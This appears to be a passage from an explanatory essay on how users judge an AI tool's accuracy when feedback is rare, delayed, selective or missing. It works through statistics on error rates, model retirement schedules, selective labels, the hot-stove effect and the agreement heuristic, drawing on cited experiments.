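Rare errors are much harder to learn about. If an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that 50 checked cases contain no error is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent. Most users would therefore see a perfect record, and they would not be careless to trust it.

A perfect record sets only a loose limit on how often the AI could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no more than 1 per cent, the handler needs about 300 cases without an error. An AI with a 1 per cent error rate would have a 5 per cent chance or less of getting that many right in a row (solving $0.99^n \le 0.05$ gives 299). If one error turns up, she needs about 473 cases in total for the same confidence. To show that the error rate is no more than one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 cases without an error, and even that rate could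 mean 100 wrong decisions a year in an office that handles 100,000 claims annually.

### When somebody checks one case in ten

In most offices nobody establishes the right answer for every case. Suppose the insurer picks one claim in ten at random for a thorough review and tells the handler the result. At 20 claims a day, she now needs about 11 weeks (1,070 claims) to collect her 107 checked cases and 30 weeks (3,000 claims) to collect her 300 clean cases.

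After 500 claims she will probably feel that she knows the AI well, because it becomes more familiar with every claim she handles. But she has seen the outcome of only 50 claims, and only those give her evidence of its accuracy. If its error rate is 1 per cent, it has made about five mistakes, and there is a 61 per cent chance that she has not learned of any of them.

The same thing would happen to the programmer if she tested only one function in ten. She would need about 1,100 functions to learn about the date problem, which at 200 a month would take five and a half months. Colleagues can shorten the wait by pooling their results. Ten handlers with 50 checked claims each have 500 between them, and if the error rate is 1 per cent, the chance that none of the 500 contains an error is less than 1 per cent. These figures assume that the insurer picks the claims at random. They do not apply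 if it reviews only claims that customers complain about, however many it reviews.

### Why late answers teach less

Delay makes feedback harder to learn from because the user has to remember what the AI advised and what she thought of the advice, then decide whether the advice caused the outcome. If she kept a perfect record and every outcome had a single cause, late feedback would teach her as much as prompt feedback.

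*Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) studies how a learner connects a late outcome with each of the actions that led to it. Researchers call this temporal credit assignment. In the standard example, a chess player learns only at the end that she has lost and must work out which of her moves caused the loss.

Forgetting is the simplest part of the problem, and a written log of the advice and the user's response largely solves it. Nguyen and colleagues model human decisions by assuming that a past event's contribution to memory shrinks as a power of the time since it happened. If the exponent were one half, for example, an event 100 steps ago would contribute a tenth as much as an event one step ago. This assumption is about memory in general, and they did not measure how quickly people forget an AI's advice.

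A log helps less when an outcome has several possible causes. Suppose a project manager takes ten suggestions from an AI on every project, and a project fails if any one of them is wrong. If each suggestion has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the project succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. A second AI is always right on eight kinds of suggestion but only 77 per cent likely to be right on each of the other two, say the cost estimates and the delivery dates. Its projects succeed with probability $0.77^2$, or about 59 per cent. The manager should treat these two AIs very differently, but their projects fail almost equally often. If every project contains the same ten kinds of suggestion, she will practically never be able to work out which AI she has from project outcomes alone. She could find out if some projects had no cost estimate or delivery date, or if somebody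 checked the suggestions separately.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues give some idea of how people handle such sequences. Participants moved through an 11-by-11 grid, looking for the most valuable of four targets. They played 40 rounds on the same grid, with up to 31 moves in each. The researchers compared their performance with several computer models. The closest match was a model that gave every move in a successful round equal credit for the target reached. Models that adjusted their estimates step by step did worse than people at first but eventually overtook them, so it was possible to learn about individual moves in this task despite the delay. The researchers think people did worse in the long run because they explored the grid much less than the models did.

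A model can match people's scores even if people don't reason as it does. But if the project manager did spread credit equally, she would blame all ten suggestions for every failed project and credit all ten for every success. She would conclude that the AI's suggestions were about 60 per cent reliable, when on average they are right 95 per cent of the time. She would also trust the suggestions that are always correct no more than the cost estimates.

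### Blaming the wrong adviser

A user working with more than one AI may correct the wrong one. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) tested this with a naval strategy game. The player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers, one recommending how many to use for defence and the other how many for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. They saw a running score during play as well as a final score, so not all the feedback was delayed until the end, but nothing showed them how much each decision had contributed to the score.

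In this game the timing of the defence mattered most. Players tended to score better when they sent out defenders late and gradually, whereas the defence adviser's pattern was to send them immediately and together. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet players who attacked early in a bad game and then kept the same defensive strategy often switched to attacking late. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, because the players changed something that had done little to cause the loss. They suggest that players may have thought they had too few aircraft left for defence, an understandable reason to hold back an attack.

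The study had 30 participants, 26 of whom were in the analysis, and each played six games. That gives at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, with at most five from each player. If half of the 26 players had shown a certain habit, the true proportion among similar people could plausibly be between about 30 and 70 per cent.

Besides being small, the study had no group of players who received quicker or more detailed feedback, so it cannot show that delay caused the misplaced corrections. The researchers inferred blame from changes in play and did not analyse the written answers players gave after each game about the advisers' mistakes. They also identified the best strategy from what scored well in these games, and players who departed from the AI's advice then faced different situations and received different advice. Some results do not fit the interpretation neatly, since players who used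 the defence adviser's pattern changed it after bad games more often than the most cautious players changed theirs. The study usefully illustrates how blame can be misplaced, but it can't establish how often this happens or how much more often it would happen with longer delays.

### When the model is gone before the answer arrives

Users of commercial AI may have less than six months with a model before the vendor replaces it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to elbalad.news' *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, dates the model's retirement from ChatGPT to 14 October, 174 days later. GPT-5.6 Sol entered ChatGPT on 9 July, and OpenAI's target for retiring it from ordinary chat is 23 December, 167 days later.

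Suppose a user starts using GPT-5.5 on its release day and each week gives it ten cases whose right answers she will eventually learn. She needs 107 answers to tell 90 per cent accuracy from 80 per cent. The table shows when she will have them, depending on how long each answer takes to arrive.

| Delay before each answer | Day on which she has 107 answers | Time left to use what she learned |
|---|---|---|
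| None | 75 | 99 days |
| 30 days | 105 | 69 days |
| 90 days | 165 | 9 days |
| One year | 440 | None: the model left 266 days earlier |

With a delay of a year, even the first feedback arrives too late, on 23 April 2027, more than six months after GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT. If models were replaced at this rate, the investor who waits eight years to learn what became of a start-up would go through about 17 of them.

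Some organisations can keep a model for longer. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* notes that developers can still reach GPT-5.5 through the API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into other software. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also describes access to some older models for organisations during a limited transition period. An insurer that builds its own tool can therefore choose a version and keep it for a while, whereas an employee who opens ChatGPT has less say. If outcomes take several months, an organisation has good reason to settle, before buying a tool, how long a version will remain available.

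The amount of warning users get before a model is removed varies. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. The company had already restored the model once, after some users said they needed more time to move their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, another older model.

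Users may not notice a change. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations continue with an equivalent newer model by default. A model can also change while keeping its name. Releasebot lists an update of 28 May that made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read and more natural in conversation. An update of 29 October made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it affected only the model that ChatGPT can switch to after they reach their message limit. Such a subscriber could use two different models in one afternoon and remember them as one. A change in style can also mislead users, as a polished explanation can.

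### What carries over to the next version

Experience with an old version is worth something, but it is hard to say how much. The updating formula at least makes the choice of weight explicit. Suppose a user saw the old version get 270 of 300 cases right, or 90 per cent. The new version is right only 80 per cent of the time, and she has now seen it get 80 of 100 cases right. If she counts all her old cases in full, her estimate for the new version is 350 out of 400, or 87.5 per cent. If she counts the old record as only 30 cases, 27 of them right, her estimate is 107 out of 130, or about 82 per cent.

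The reverse happens if the new version is better. If it gets 97 of 100 new cases right, her estimate is about 92 per cent with the full old record and about 95 with the reduced one. Giving the old record little weight therefore works better when versions differ a lot, but it discards good evidence when they barely differ. She can't use the formula to find out which situation she is in, and a vendor's claim of general improvement doesn't settle it either, because a model can improve on average and get worse at the particular task she uses it for.

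There is little direct evidence of how people make this choice. In the original experiment, Biswas and colleagues found that people carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate started the next believing it to be about 3 points more accurate. The researchers consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict, since it is reasonable to expect one assistant's abilities to have something in common. More importantly here, the task changed while the assistant stayed the same, which is the opposite of what happens when a vendor replaces a model. The result gives some reason to doubt that users will start afresh with a new version, but it does not show what they will do.

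When the model changes, what the handler has learned about the claims will still be true, such as that handwritten ones are often ambiguous, but what she has learned about the AI may not be. The next version may correctly read a form that the old one misread. A clean record on rare errors is an especially unreliable guide to the new version, because 300 correct answers from the old version put no limit on the new one's error rate unless the two fail in similar ways. If she has recorded the right answers to the old claims, she can test the new version on them at once instead of waiting another year for new outcomes.

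## How to find the errors that feedback hides

Old claims with known right answers are a good test of a new version only if they include the kinds of claim it might get wrong. In most offices, the collection is just whichever claims happened to get feedback. A user's memory of how the AI has performed is limited in the same way, so she can get prompt, accurate feedback on hundreds of claims and still be mistaken about the AI.

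### When only some answers come back

Suppose an accounts department uses an AI to find overcharges in suppliers' invoices. (All the office, factory and shop figures below are invented.) Of 1,000 invoices, 100 contain an overcharge. The AI flags 70 of these, along with 90 correct invoices. An auditor investigates the flagged invoices, and the department pays the rest without checking them.

| | Overcharged | Correct | Total |
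|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged and paid | 30 | 810 | 840 |

The auditor sees that the AI was right about 70 invoices out of 160, or 44 per cent. Over all 1,000 invoices, it was right about 880, or 88 per cent. But she sees none of the 30 overcharges it missed.

Her figure of 44 per cent is correct for flagged invoices. She would be wrong to apply it to the AI as a whole, or to assume that the AI finds all the overcharging because she never hears of a miss. She could easily make both mistakes at once, underestimating the AI's overall accuracy and overestimating how much of the overcharging it finds.

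She may then ask for the wrong improvement. Suppose she complains about false alarms, and the vendor makes the AI flag fewer invoices. It now flags 60, and 50 of them contain an overcharge. The success rate she sees rises from 44 to 83 per cent, but the AI misses 50 overcharges instead of 30. It also raises 80 fewer false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed overcharge costs less than four wasted investigations. She can't see the extra missed overcharges in the success rate, and would have to notice that the number found had fallen from 70 to 50.

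We can learn very little about overall accuracy from the 160 investigations. The original AI would have judged 910 of the 1,000 invoices correctly if none of the 840 unflagged ones contained an overcharge, but only 70 if all of them did. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 7 and 91 per cent. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range but not to an exact figure.

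*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single values only by adding two assumptions. The first is that among cases with the same recorded features, whether anyone sees the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome seen. The accounts department violates the second assumption because it never investigates unflagged invoices. If the auditor also opened a few unflagged invoices that seemed suspicious to her, she would probably violate the first, since her suspicion may come from something the records leave out.

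Knowing how common overcharging is would help her much more. If the company once investigated every invoice and found overcharges in 10 per cent, she should expect about 100 in the next 1,000. The AI has found 70, so it has probably missed about 30. If she knows only that the rate is between 8 and 12 per cent, it has missed between about 10 and 50. She will then know that some overcharges remain, though not which invoices contain them. If someone discovers an overcharge in a paid invoice by accident, she should also take that seriously, because most such errors are never discovered.

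### How selection builds confidence

Selective feedback can also make a useless AI look good. Suppose 90 per cent of insurance claims are genuine and an AI picks at random which ones to pay. About 90 per cent of the claims it picks will be genuine. If the claims handler finds out only whether the paid claims were genuine, she sees about nine successes for every failure.

Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 work addressed this problem for people's confidence in their own judgment. In their model, confidence depends on experience and on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. The handler sees frequent successes, so her confidence can keep growing even though the AI has no skill. This is one way Kahneman's illusion of validity can persist through years of practice. She should compare the success rate she sees with the rate random selection would produce.

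Hogarth and colleagues cite work on survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a process only by the cases that survived it. In one of their examples, mutual fund companies drop funds that perform poorly, which makes the industry's past returns look better than they were. An organisation that chooses among AI tools can make a similar mistake. If it tests ten tools on 20 cases each, and every tool has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the highest score will average about 93 per cent. The top-scoring tool therefore needs a second test on new cases before the organisation relies on its score.

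### When the user's own decision hides the answer

In the accounts department, the AI's flags determine which answers come back, but in other settings the user's final decision does. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model this situation mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* In their model, a person supervises a machine that makes repeated recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and she finds out whether it was right only if she decides to act. They show that she may never make up her mind about the machine, regularly overruling it but never ignoring it completely. She may also come to believe that the machine is better than she is when it isn't.

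The second failure could happen as follows. Suppose the auditor now decides for herself which invoices to investigate, and that she and the AI disagree about 200 of them. She investigates 100 that she suspects but the AI would pass, and finds overcharges in 30, so she was right about 30 and the AI was right about 70. The AI flags the other 100, but she doesn't suspect them, so nobody investigates. Only 10 of them contain an overcharge, so she was right about 90. She was right in 120 of the 200 disagreements, but she sees the results of only the 100 she investigated, where the AI was right more often.

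The analysis shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how common they are. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* notes that people may overrule good machines because the setting prevents them from learning which adviser is better, although this behavior is often attributed to "algorithm aversion", an inherent mistrust of machines. A manager whose staff keep overruling an accurate AI should therefore find out which outcomes they see before concluding that they are prejudiced against it.

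Researchers who evaluate AI tools face the same difficulty, which they call the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes choosing at random which cases come with an AI recommendation, so that the cases decided with and without one are comparable. An organisation could use this method to find out whether the AI improves its decisions, but it would not, by itself, show an individual auditor what was in the invoices she left alone.

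### How people fill in missing answers

People may fill these gaps themselves. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) gave people selective and biased feedback on a simple decision task and found that it did not impair their performance. People retained more than the outcomes they had seen, because they had reconstructed some of their experience from general knowledge of the task.

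A follow-up, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010), tested this idea in three experiments. In some conditions feedback depended on the participant's decision, and in others it depended on the outcome. The results supported the view that when people get no feedback on a case, they remember the outcome they considered most likely as if it had happened.

This habit could make the auditor's estimate of the AI's accuracy more realistic. An unflagged invoice is most likely correct, since 810 of the 840 are, so she would remember all 840 as correct. She would then credit the AI with 910 right answers out of 1,000. That estimate of 91 per cent is much closer to the true 88 per cent than the 44 per cent she observed. But she would also believe that the AI catches every overcharge, when it catches 70 per cent of them.

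Her estimate would be the same even if the AI were much worse. If it had missed 300 overcharges instead of 30, it would be right about only 610 invoices. But 540 of the 840 unflagged invoices would still be correct, so "correct" would remain the best guess for each one, and she would still estimate 91 per cent. Filling in the most likely answer works well for common outcomes but is a poor way to count rare exceptions, which may be the AI's most expensive mistakes.

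The participants in these experiments were learning to make decisions themselves, not how far to trust an adviser. With an AI, there is a further risk that the auditor will base her best guess about an unseen invoice on the AI's own recommendation, and so end up checking the AI's answers against themselves.

Recent experiments on AI advice leave open whether people do this. Ahn and colleagues compared people who received complete feedback with people who received none. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also compares feedback with no feedback, and concludes that seeing the right answers is crucial for learning how reliable the advice is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, gave no explicit feedback. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the one behind the AI's recommendations.)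 It suggests that later experiments could tell people the right answer, the AI's accuracy, or how both they and the AI had done, to see whether they learn about the AI or about themselves. A test of selective feedback would need another condition, in which people learn the answer only when they act.

### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Complete records can also mislead if people act on an AI's predictions before the outcome is known. Suppose a factory's AI warns engineers that 100 pumps are about to fail, and 60 of them would fail if left alone. The engineers service all 100 and prevent 40 of those failures, but 20 pumps still fail. Someone who counts the failures would conclude that the warnings were 20 per cent accurate, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

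If $a$ is the share of warnings that were correct and $e$ is the share of those failures that servicing prevents, the accuracy that people see is:

$$\text{apparent accuracy}=a(1-e)$$

Here that is $0.6\times(1-\tfrac{2}{3})=0.2$. Better servicing makes the AI look less accurate, and if the engineers had prevented all 60 failures, its accuracy would have looked like zero. The manager also can't work out the AI's true accuracy from the 20 per cent alone, because she would see the same figure if the AI were right 20 per cent of the time and the servicing were useless, or if the AI were always right and servicing prevented 80 per cent of failures. Dropping the AI and the servicing would cause no extra failures in the first case, but 80 more for every 100 warnings in the second.

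Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Suppose a supermarket's AI lists 100 products that it expects to sell badly, and the staff move them to the bottom shelf to make room for others. In their old places, 30 of them would have sold badly. On the bottom shelf, another 50 do too. The AI now looks 80 per cent accurate when it was right about only 30 per cent. If $h$ is the share of wrong predictions that the action makes come true, then:

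$$\text{apparent accuracy}=a+(1-a)h$$

Here that is $0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{5}{7}=0.8$. If 30 per cent of all the shop's products would have sold badly in their old places, the AI could have picked its 100 at random and looked just as good.

The supermarket's mistake will probably last longer than the factory's. If the engineers stop trusting the warnings and ignore them, more pumps will fail, and the warnings will start to look accurate again. Those failures are expensive, but they correct the mistake. The supermarket's staff see four out of five predictions come true, so they have good reason to keep moving products to the bottom shelf, which keeps the predictions looking accurate.

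In both cases, a manager can look for changes in the AI's apparent accuracy when people respond differently, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose a staff shortage means that the engineers can service only 50 of the next 100 pumps. Ten of the pumps they service fail, as do 30 of those they leave alone. The warnings now seem 40 per cent accurate instead of 20. If the supermarket moved only half of its listed products, its AI's apparent accuracy would fall from 80 to 55 per cent.

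This comparison is fair only if the cases people left alone resemble the others. If the engineers skip the pumps that sound healthy, those pumps will fail less often than the rest would have if left alone, and the warnings will seem less accurate than they are. Pumps left alone because of a shortage of spare parts probably make a better comparison, provided the shortage affects healthy and failing pumps equally.

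Sometimes the action leaves evidence. An engineer who takes a pump apart may find a cracked bearing, which suggests that the warning was correct even though the pump never failed. The factory should therefore record what the engineers find as well as how many pumps break down. The supermarket has no such evidence, because no one can tell from an unsold packet on the bottom shelf whether it would have sold at eye level.

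### When a bad start ends the trial

Users can also lose access to feedback by giving up on an AI. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this kind of problem the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They offer it as an alternative to the usual explanations of why people and organisations resist change, such as a general dislike of risk. People can seem just as resistant because they repeat what worked and drop what didn't.

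Suppose 100 people each try an AI on five tasks and give up if it makes two or more mistakes. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that any one of them abandons it is:

$$1-0.8^5-5\times0.2\times0.8^4\approx0.26$$

About 26 people therefore give up on a tool that is right four times out of five. About 33 others see five right answers in a row and overestimate it at first, but they keep using it, so later mistakes bring their estimates down. The people who gave up saw it get about 55 per cent of answers right on average, and their estimates stay there because they see no more results. Even after everyone else has learned the true figure of 80 per cent, the average estimate among the 100 will be about 73 per cent, although nobody has misread or misremembered a result.

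Denrell's later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners who use a disappointing option less often but don't drop it. Suppose a satisfied user gives the AI 20 tasks a week, while a disappointed one gives it two. The satisfied user will see another 100 results in five weeks, but the disappointed one will need 50 weeks. By then, a vendor that replaces its models every six months will be close to replacing them for the second time.

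The disappointed user may also give the AI only the easiest tasks. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar problem with managers, who notice when an employee falls short but seldom learn how much more the employee could have done. Even if the AI completes every easy task, the user won't find out whether it could now manage a harder one.

Giving up early can still be sensible, because five trials take little effort and the same rule would lead people to reject an AI with 60 per cent accuracy about 66 per cent of the time. But a longer trial works better. If people try 20 tasks and give up after the same proportion of mistakes, eight or more, only about 3 per cent abandon the AI with 80 per cent accuracy, while about 58 per cent still reject the one with 60 per cent accuracy.

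Some evidence suggests that an AI's mistakes make people reluctant to rely on it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on an AI system that stated how confident it was. The value of their bets fell by 1.4 after they saw confident wrong answers. Right answers given with low confidence affected them much less. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that people relied less on the AI after it misled them. But both experiments measured what people did on later questions, so participants kept seeing the AI's output. The hot-stove effect would be stronger in an office where a disappointed user can close the program.

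People can neglect a useful tool without any bad experience of it. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked participants to use five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could also consult the predictions of a statistical equation, which were correct for 77 per cent of the jurors. In all three experiments, they seldom consulted the predictions, did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

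To tell these explanations apart, a manager can ask people who don't use the AI how often they tried it, what happened and when they stopped. If people who tried it five times rate it poorly and people who used it 500 times rate it well, the hot-stove effect is a likely cause. She should also check that the two groups do the same kind of work, because the AI may really be worse at the tasks done by people who gave up.

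### Whether over-trust or under-trust lasts longer

Research on trust between strangers suggests that under-trust lasts longer than over-trust. The blog post *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment in which Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) gave 120 people €7.50 each to play a trust game. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one, and they generally underestimated how trustworthy the others were. Those who learned how every person would have behaved, including the people they had not trusted, became less cynical than those who received feedback only after trusting someone or received none.

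Fetchenhauer and colleagues, quoted in Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, explain people's cynicism about others by pointing out that someone who trusts the wrong person finds out, but someone who distrusts an honest person usually doesn't. They also mention that people may systematically underestimate others because misplaced trust is harmful. Both explanations could be true, but since more complete feedback reduced the cynicism, missing information seems to be at least part of the cause.

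The same reasoning applies to an AI if the user finds out whether it was right only when she follows its advice. Often, though, people find out by checking the AI's work, and they check less when they trust it. Suppose an AI summarises contracts and makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of the summaries. One legal assistant distrusts it and reads every contract herself. After 50 contracts she has found about five mistakes, so she has a fair idea of how good it is. Her colleague checks the first five summaries and stops if she finds no mistakes, which has a 59 per cent chance of happening. She can then go on trusting the AI too much until one of its mistakes causes trouble.

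Which error lasts therefore depends on whether trusting the AI gives the user more right answers or fewer:

| When the right answer appears | What experience tends to correct | What tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the user follows the AI | Over-trust | Under-trust |
| Only if the user checks the AI's work | Under-trust | Over-trust |
| Only for cases that the AI flags | Mistaken beliefs about flagged cases | Mistaken beliefs about unflagged cases |
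| For every case, whatever the user does | Both over-trust and under-trust | Neither |

The table assumes that acting on the AI's output doesn't change the outcome. In the supermarket, for example, following the AI would strengthen over-trust.

The error that lasts longer can do less harm. If the first assistant handles 1,000 contracts a year and takes half an hour to read each, she spends 500 hours to find about 100 mistakes. Reading every contract is worthwhile only if the average mistake would take more than five hours to fix. She has the figures to calculate this, but her colleague, who doesn't know how many mistakes there are, does not.

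## What people go by when they never learn the right answer

A legal assistant who never finds out which contract summaries were wrong will still form an opinion of the AI that wrote them. She may go by how often it agrees with her own reading, how sure it sounds or how well it explains itself. Experiments on whether people can judge an adviser this way have had mixed results. In some, people who received no feedback still came to favour the more accurate adviser, while in others they followed an adviser that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right. How often the participants were right themselves explains much of the difference.

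### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments with chatbots that argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

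The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched answers.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students went through the same procedure but never learned the right answers. The third assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not, and half of them saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows the results for conversations.

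| Percentage who switched to the adviser's answer on the last question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38 | not tested | 48 |

Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser lost no influence by giving four wrong answers in a row. Switching rates were so high in the first two experiments partly because the student felt very unsure about the last question. The researchers calculated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching was much less common.

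The unhelpful adviser's lead in the bottom row, 48 to 38, is probably due to chance. Those two groups had only 97 students in total, and by a rough calculation the true difference could range from a 10-point lead for the helpful adviser to a 30-point lead for the unhelpful one. The 46-point gap among students who received feedback is far too large to be due to chance.

That gap shows that students learned from feedback, but not that it helped them on the last question. In the third experiment, every adviser was wrong on that question, including those with a perfect record. The 67 per cent who followed the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer they had been confident about. In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting (the first four conversations) didn't match the target setting (the fifth).

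Students without feedback noticed some of the false arguments. In the second experiment's first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 88 per cent of students who disagreed with it switched to its answer when it argued for the right one, and 54 per cent when it argued for a wrong one. Afterwards, they estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others. But their doubts made no difference on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

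The fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers, and all 263 people who made decisions in it received feedback. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, 83 per cent accepted the chatbot's answer and 50 per cent accepted the human's. So people trusted the AI before they had any evidence about it, and feedback mostly lowered that trust when the AI was wrong. On the last question, 90 per cent switched to a helpful chatbot's answer and 55 per cent to a mixed one's. A user who gets no feedback would start with the same high trust and have little reason to lower it.

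Nobody paid the participants for right answers, and the first three experiments used students at one American university. People with more at stake might have been harder to persuade.

### Judging an adviser by how often it agrees

People who can't check an adviser's answers against the truth can instead judge its accuracy by how often it agrees with them. This is called the agreement heuristic. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) explains when it works.

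Suppose the insurance claims handler decides whether to pay or refuse each claim before she looks at the AI's recommendation. (The office figures below are invented.) She is right with probability $a$ and the AI is right with probability $b$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about a claim that the AI gets wrong. They are both right with probability $ab$ and both wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. With only two possible decisions, two wrong ones must be the same, so:

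$$\text{agreement}=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

The next table shows how often she would agree with two AIs. The last column gives the number of claims she would need to tell them apart, using the same error rates as the earlier calculation of 107 cases.

| Handler's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is 60% accurate | Agreement with an AI that is 90% accurate | Claims needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
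| 90% | 58% | 82% | 29 |
| 70% | 54% | 66% | 132 |
| 60% | 52% | 58% | 540 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

If she knew the right answers, she would need only 17 claims. A handler who is right 90 per cent of the time loses fairly little by judging the AI against her own decisions instead, but one who is right 60 per cent of the time might need months. At 50 per cent she is effectively guessing, so a good AI will agree with her exactly as often as a bad one. Below 50 per cent, the better AI will agree with her less often than the worse one.

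She would also be mistaken to treat the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy. A handler with 70 per cent accuracy agrees with the better AI on 66 per cent of claims, which is 24 points below its true accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung note that anyone who makes mistakes will underestimate a good adviser in this way. (For an adviser that is wrong more often than not, the error goes in the other direction.) She could correct for this by rearranging the formula:

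$$b=\frac{\text{agreement}+a-1}{2a-1}$$

Here that gives $(0.66+0.7-1)/0.4=0.9$, which is correct. But she has to know her own accuracy, and in an office without feedback she probably doesn't. If she thinks she is right 80 per cent of the time, she will estimate the AI's accuracy at only 77 per cent.

Agreement is more informative when a question has many possible answers, because two people who are both wrong will rarely give the same wrong answer. If there are five options and every wrong answer is equally likely, a handler who is right half the time would agree with the worse AI on 35 per cent of claims and with the better one on 46 per cent. This may help explain an older result that Jones and colleagues discuss, in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without any feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that their own questions, which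 had only two possible answers, gave participants less information.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people could learn about advisers from two-way choices. In their first experiment, they asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots, and adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70 per cent of the time. Four virtual advisers, with photographs and voices, each gave advice about 100 times. Two were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent, and their errors were independent of the participant's. By the formula, participants would agree with the better advisers 62 per cent of the time and the worse ones 54 per cent.

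That difference is small, but the more accurate advisers had more influence on people's decisions even in the half of the sample that received no feedback. Those people also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more competent, though the difference in ratings could have been due to chance.

### When the user and the AI make the same mistakes

The claims handler's errors and the AI's may not be independent. A forged receipt that looks genuine could fool both of them. Let $s$ be the share of claims that they both get wrong. She alone is wrong on $1-a-s$ of the claims and the AI alone is wrong on $1-b-s$. These are the only claims on which they disagree, so:

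$$\text{agreement}=1-(1-a-s)-(1-b-s)=a+b-1+2s$$

If her accuracy and the AI's stay the same, each extra percentage point of shared errors raises their agreement rate by two points. So an AI can agree with her more often because it is more accurate or because it makes more of the same mistakes, and she can't tell which from the agreement rate.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, built three AI models to separate these two possibilities. They asked 301 people to predict the outcomes of speed dates, first alone and then with a model's prediction. For the first 20 dates, the researchers chose cases on which most people had felt confident in a pilot study. The majority had been right about 14 of them and wrong about six. Each model was also right about 14, but the three differed in which mistakes they made:

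| Errors shared with the majority | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with actual participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 40% | 45% |
| 3 of 6 | 70% | 67% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 90% |

The participants then made predictions about ten more dates that people had felt unsure about, and all three models gave the same predictions for them. Nobody learned whether any prediction was correct. People who had agreed with their model more often in the first part followed it more in the second, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The groups with the lowest and highest agreement differed by about a third of a standard deviation on one measure of reliance and half a standard deviation on the other. People who had agreed more often also rated their model as more accurate, although all three models had been equally accurate.

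They had also come to rely most on the least useful model, the one that always matched the majority and so could not have corrected any of the majority's mistakes. The 40 per cent model agreed with the majority only when the majority was right, and the majority was wrong half the time when the two disagreed. A person who looked again whenever that model disagreed would have found all six errors.

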